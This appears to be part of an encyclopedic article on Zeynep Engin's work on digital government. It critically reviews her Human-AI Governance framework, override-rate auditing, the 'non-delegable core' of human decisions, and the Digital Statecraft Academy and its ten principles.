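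India has strong infrastructure and services, but the layer between them is weak. Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system, and the country's UPI payment system handles more than 10 billion transactions a month. Yet officials introduced algorithms to decide who qualifies for benefits without corresponding rules on transparency and oversight, and the failures hurt vulnerable people. Of the paper's real examples, this is the closest to the benefit case.

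In the United Kingdom, the GOV.UK website and its shared tools for payments and notifications work well, but a government policy paper in January 2025 described the underlying systems as old, costly and "crumbling". That month, ministers merged several digital bodies into one to reduce fragmentation.

These comparisons show that the framework can describe very different countries and help locate their weak points. The paper concludes that the cases "validate" the framework, which is too strong. It selects countries that already had systems in several layers and plenty of information about them, so it includes no country where the whole effort failed. It also gives no scores, although it proposes indicators for measuring each layer. The two best performers are small, rich states, whereas India and Britain have far larger populations and more complicated governments, so size and wealth could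 explain much of the difference.

The framework is also so flexible that it can fit almost any country after the fact. If higher layers depend on lower ones, Britain's good services on poor infrastructure and India's success with payments despite weak data analysis should both be problems for it. The paper explains both by allowing layers to develop at different speeds and to connect directly. It even describes Britain's path as "top-down" in one part and "middle-out" in another.

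The paper acknowledges that the framework was tested mainly retrospectively, and it calls for studies that follow countries over time. In a demanding study of this kind, researchers would name each country's weakest layer in advance, then check whether its new projects stall there.

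## Proposals for governing AI agents, and the Digital Statecraft Academy (2025 and 2026)

The Algorithmic State Architecture had left open the practical question of how to tell whether an official still makes a decision or only approves what the software produces. Engin returned to this question in May 2025, in a preprint she wrote alone. *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* proposed tracking how people and AI systems share authority, autonomy and accountability. The *Journal of Responsible Technology* published a revised version in 2026.

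Engin's main concern was agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step instruction. Regulators and engineers usually sort AI by fixed labels. The EU's AI Act has four tiers of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and engineers describe a system as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, depending on how closely a person controls it.

Engin gives two reasons why such labels fail. First, risk depends on the setting. A language model needs little oversight when it helps someone write a short story, but a great deal when a hospital uses it for diagnosis. Second, developers keep changing their systems. Unlike a medicine, which stays the same after approval, an AI system may behave differently after an update.

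The first reason has limited force against the AI Act, which, as Engin acknowledges, already sorts systems mainly by use. The second is stronger, because a system's role can grow within a single approved use without any event that would prompt a regulator to reclassify it.

### Dimensions, continua and thresholds

HAIG has three dimensions:

- **Decision authority** is about who decides: the person, the system or some mixture of the two.
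- **Process autonomy** is how much the system does without human involvement.
- **Accountability configuration** is how responsibility for the outcome falls on the people and organisations involved.

Autonomy and authority can vary independently. A bank's fraud software may scan every payment unaided but only flag suspicious ones for staff, which gives it high autonomy and little authority. If the bank lets it block payments, its authority rises while its autonomy stays the same.

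Each dimension is a continuum from human-led to AI-led, and systems can move along it in either direction. Several online platforms handed most content moderation to AI, then brought people back after wrongful removals damaged trust. Some hospitals scaled back automated sepsis warnings because staff were tired of the alerts. Engin therefore does not treat greater autonomy as progress. She warns that regulators who borrow the industry's language of "stages" may come to see greater autonomy as inevitable rather than as a choice.

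Thresholds are the points on these scales where the existing kind of oversight stops working. Engin identifies four main ones.

| Threshold | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification to delegation | People can't check every output, so they check samples | A tax office audits some automated assessments |
| Process to outcome | People can't fully follow the workings, so they judge results | Statistical software advises judges |
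| Information to authority | The system starts making decisions it used to inform | Medical software decides certain standard cases |
| Individual to collective | Results depend on how several systems interact | A city's traffic, energy and emergency systems coordinate |

She would keep the AI Act's tiers as a minimum and use the dimensions to adjust oversight within them. For example, diagnostic software and recruitment software are both "high-risk", but doctors usually make the final decision on a diagnosis, whereas recruitment software may reject candidates before anyone sees them. Recruitment software therefore calls for closer attention to who has authority.

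### Dimensional governance and the override rate

Engin developed the regulatory side of HAIG with the statistician David Hand. In their *Data & Policy* commentary, they call their approach dimensional governance. Regulators would measure a system's position on the three scales, set thresholds that trigger particular duties, and move those thresholds as evidence accumulates.

Their model is credit scoring, which Hand had studied in the 1990s. Lenders score borrowers on a continuous scale and choose a cut-off, which they can tighten in a recession. They can also change the definition of a "good" customer. The categories remain useful, though it is clear to everyone that people chose the boundaries.

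An invented example shows what this could add. A hospital buys a tool that reads scans. The contract describes the tool as advisory, and a doctor signs every report. In the first year, doctors override the tool on 30% of scans. Three years later, they override it on 2%. The contract still calls the tool advisory and doctors still sign every report, but in practice the tool now determines nearly every result. If the hospital had set a threshold of 5%, a fall below it would have triggered stronger powers to override the tool and formal rules on who is responsible for its mistakes.

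Engin and Hand suggest auditing override rates for this purpose. A low rate alone doesn't show that doctors have lost authority, because the tool may have improved so much that they independently agree with it. The hospital could ask doctors to read a sample of scans before they see the tool's answer. If they disagree with it on 12% of these but normally override only 2%, they are deferring to the tool on about 10%, or 1,000 scans a year, and real authority has moved. If they disagree on only 2% of the sample, they have probably kept their authority and the tool has improved.

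Movable thresholds also make planning harder. If the regulator raised the limit from 5% to 10%, a tool with an override rate of 7% would face new duties although nothing about it had changed. Engin and Hand reply that firms would have a different kind of certainty, because they would know the dimensions, the current thresholds and the process for changing them. Engin and Hand also warn against changing thresholds in response to every minor fluctuation.

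This reply is reasonable, since businesses already cope with tax rates that change by a known procedure. But much depends on details that Engin and Hand leave open, such as how much notice firms would get and whether existing products could keep the old threshold.

Measurement is the bigger problem. A lender can eventually check its scores against whether borrowers repaid, but no comparable outcome reveals a tool's true level of "authority". Engin and Hand point out that governments rely on constructed measures such as GDP, but acknowledge that validated measures for their own dimensions still need extensive research. Engin calls the lack of long-term evidence HAIG's most significant limitation. She presents the thresholds as predictions about where oversight will have difficulty, which researchers could test by following real deployments over several years.

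Other researchers have made different trade-offs. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) keeps five fixed levels of permitted autonomy and ties each to the accountability an organisation is willing to accept. This is easier to apply, but it brings back the steps that Engin criticises. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) gives a formula for the point at which accountability can fail in groups of people and AI agents that influence one another in a loop. The limit is 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the smallest loop, so a loop of four has a limit of 0.75. The formula is more exact than anything in HAIG, though a regulator would still have to measure the agents' autonomy.

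### The non-delegable core

Engin and Hand think some decisions should stay with people however well AI performs. They introduced this idea in June 2025 in *The Non-Delegable Core*, where they also proposed "AI audit courts" and "algorithmic juries". They developed the argument with 15 co-authors in the July 2026 paper on digital statecraft.

A decision belongs to the core if it determines fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or needs moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. Engin and colleagues give bail, welfare and child protection as examples. A person must take part in making such a decision, not just check it afterwards. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone*, a paper on expert work, gives a practical reason to distrust later checks: people who monitor a highly reliable system become complacent and less vigilant.

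The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues leave open whether a machine could judge as well as a person and focus on who is accountable for the decision. Engineers can make software answerable, in the sense that others can inspect its records and reasoning, but accountability requires someone whom the public can sanction, remove or overrule. Using a second AI to check the first doesn't help, because it lengthens the chain of responsibility without reaching a person.

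Better software makes this harder, a problem Engin and Hand call the accountability-capability paradox. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an official reviews 1,000 automated bail decisions and catches 80% of the software's errors but wrongly overturns 5% of its correct decisions.

- If the software makes 100 errors, she corrects 80 and spoils 45 of the 900 correct decisions. Her review prevents 35 errors overall.
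- If a better version makes 10 errors, she corrects 8 and spoils about 50 of the 990 correct decisions. Her review now adds about 42 errors.

A department that counted only errors would tell her to stop intervening, and she would then no longer be making the decisions, though she might still sign them.

The paper's main real example, Australia's Robodebt scheme, fits this paradox less well, because the system failed by being wrong, not by being too good to question. Officials gradually removed human review of automated debt notices, and hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful. The case is still strong evidence that automation can obscure responsibility, since it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

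The most serious objection is that a well-designed algorithm can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and contest. Two judges may treat identical cases differently without being able to explain why. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026), a law article that defends human adjudication, discusses a similar objection, that human rulings are often opaque too, with reasons supplied afterwards. If so, insisting on a human decision could leave the person affected worse off.

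Engin and colleagues accept that these advantages are real, but reply that consistency and openness improve what a system does without making anyone accountable for it.

The reply succeeds against a system for which nobody is responsible, but it does not show that a person must take part in every decision. According to the paper, ministers in traditional government were responsible for every decision made under their authority, yet they cannot have taken part in most of them. A law could make a named official responsible for an algorithm's decisions in the same way, and let parliament remove that official if the decisions went wrong.

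To rule this out, Engin and colleagues need another of their arguments, that rules written in advance can't cover every case and someone must judge the unexpected ones. This argument is persuasive for taking a child from a family but much weaker for a benefit award that follows from a simple formula, even though they count welfare decisions among their examples. The case for the core is therefore strongest where the decision needs judgement, and the other three criteria probably make the core too broad.

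They also extend the core to patterns that no single decision reveals. Removing one social media post rarely threatens democracy, but millions of removals could narrow public debate. In such cases, they would let software make the individual decisions but ask for continuous monitoring by an institution that can correct the pattern. This is sensible, but it stretches the term "non-delegable", because software still makes most of the decisions.

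### The Digital Statecraft Academy

Engin co-founded the Digital Statecraft Academy to teach these ideas to people in government. The full list of her co-founders is unclear, but seven people wrote the Academy's founding document, *The Digital Statecraft Manifesto v1.0* (2025): Engin, Hand, Stefaan Verhulst, Emily Gardner, Jon Crowcroft, Philip Treleaven and Tim Gordon. All but Gordon had been directors of Data for Policy CIC, so the Academy grew largely out of that network.

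The manifesto came out on 2 September 2025. It presents digital statecraft as an essential discipline for leaders who govern with data and AI, and sets out plans for a fellowship in Cambridge. The Academy held an official launch in London.

According to the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure's announcement, *Digital Governance Fellowship* (2026), the fellowship lasts 12 months and is mostly for policymakers, civil servants and others who work with technology in public service. Fellows spend a week in Cambridge, work with mentors and complete a project on a real problem. The four subjects are digital public infrastructure, data-driven policy, algorithmic governance and government technology. These closely match the four layers of Engin's Algorithmic State Architecture, so the course teaches that framework as well as the wider field.

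The Academy's partners include Microsoft, Data for Policy, Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, Cambridge University Press, The GovLab and CDPI itself. Microsoft's involvement is awkward because the programme warns about governments' dependence on large technology companies. CDPI doesn't specify what Microsoft contributes. The partnership is not evidence that Microsoft influenced the teaching, but the Academy would be easier to judge if it published the terms.

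The first fellows met at Jesus College, Cambridge, in April 2026. Verhulst's account for Data Stewards describes a debate about "AI sovereignty". Participants preferred to talk about agency, meaning the ability to make meaningful choices without owning every chip and model. They also warned against treating AI as completely different from earlier technologies, because governments had already faced concentrated power and dependency in telecommunications.

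Verhulst reports that successful AI projects often began in human resources, finance or operations, where staff had a specific problem to solve, rather than in the IT department. He attributes no remarks to individuals because the meeting was held under the Chatham House Rule. He also co-wrote the manifesto, so he is not an independent witness to the programme's success.

By September 2026 the Academy was taking applications for a second year, according to Arts Lounge NYC's *DSA Cambridge Fellowship 2027 Opens Applications for Global Leaders* (2026).

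### Ability, legitimacy and the ten principles

The residential week also contributed to the July 2026 paper, whose 17 authors include some of the fellows. Several work in government in Britain, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the US state of Maryland, but write in a personal capacity. The paper is conceptual and uses no new data.

Engin and colleagues argue that a state needs both ability and legitimacy. Ability is the practical power to govern, while legitimacy requires a justification for that power and a way to hold it to account. Ability alone leads to "authoritarian efficiency", and legitimacy alone leads to "institutional impotence". This applies both to governing *over* digital systems, such as regulating a platform, and to governing *with* them, such as using software to award benefits.

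| | Over digital systems | With digital systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can the regulator check what a platform tells it? | Can the department understand and correct its own software? |
| Legitimacy | What entitles the state to set the platform's rules? | Who answers to the claimant for a decision? |

Two of the ten principles apply throughout. *Public interest first* makes the public interest the main standard for judging any arrangement. Under *human-machine complementarity*, governments should combine human judgement with machine capability. Neglecting either counts as a failure, and that includes refusing to use a system that would clearly help people.

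Four principles are about ability. *Governability by design* requires governments to build in inspection and correction from the start, beginning with what they ask of suppliers. The paper cites Basel II as a warning. Under these international banking rules, banks disclosed their risk models to regulators who often couldn't assess them, and the consequences became visible in the 2008 financial crisis. *Systemic coherence* requires a clear line of responsibility from the hardware to the final decision. It doesn't require joining every database, because privacy law may require some to stay separate.

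*Hybrid institutions* would use software to monitor decisions at scale and people to judge what it finds. A parliament that reviews an algorithm once a session sees only a record of past decisions. *Adaptive governance* keeps HAIG's central idea that oversight should change when people and machines start to share authority differently.

The remaining four are about legitimacy. *Human centricity and civic agency* covers people's ability to understand and challenge the systems that govern them, including platforms where they are users, not citizens. *Accountable and traceable authority* requires each decision to be traceable to an identifiable person and to the public that person represents, through the right level of government. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls the data protection and medical device rules for the AI those services use.

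*Judgment across time* concerns decisions that are hard to reverse and harms that build up slowly. A police force might send more patrols to one district, record more crime there, and train its software on those records. Each patrol could be justified even as the overall pattern became steadily less fair. The last principle is the *non-delegable core*.

The list changed as the Academy discussed it. *The 10 Principles of Digital Statecraft* (2026), the Academy's slides from a fellowship workshop that February, gave more prominence to digital autonomy and international standards. By July neither was a separate principle, though dependence on foreign infrastructure had become part of traceable authority.

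Engin and colleagues describe the principles as a practical diagnostic, but that description fits some principles better than others. An auditor could check whether a contract lets a department inspect its software, but would find it much harder to establish whether a government had shown "judgment across time". The paper also leaves later researchers to decide where the non-delegable core begins in particular fields, so a welfare minister could not yet use it to decide which awards need an official.

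The main AI risk the paper discusses is the loss of democratic accountability. It warns of a "technocratic leviathan", a highly automated state with little transparency, and of "platform sovereignty", in which technology companies take over governing functions. It agrees with AI safety researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, that more capable systems are harder to oversee. It doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe or predict that AI will escape human control.

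### Reception

Independent researchers have engaged little with these proposals so far. Madugula, Esteva de la Rosa and Shankar (2026) cite HAIG in *The Dynamic Verifiable Multi-Agent Human Agentic Loyalty Loop (DVM-HALL) Model*, a study of AI agents that shop for people. They endorse HAIG's view of AI as a "relational partner" but don't measure its dimensions or test its thresholds.

The one claim of practical use comes from Roval, a software vendor, which names Engin and Hand's paper in *AI agent risk classification* as the academic foundation for its product's three-part risk scoring. This suggests that the idea is simple enough to build into software, but a vendor has an interest in citing research, and its claim is not evidence that the scores predict failures.

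Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about the problem. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that AI agents need more than a human in the loop. *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, also describes agents by several dimensions instead of one label. Its four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) describe the agent itself. Engin's dimensions also cover the people around the agent and who answers for the result, so support for one scheme doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

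Liz Kendall, then the UK's technology secretary, praised the Academy's "importance and timeliness", according to Engin and colleagues. However, no government appears to have written HAIG or the ten principles into its rules, and no independent team appears to have tested whether oversight fails at the thresholds Engin predicts.
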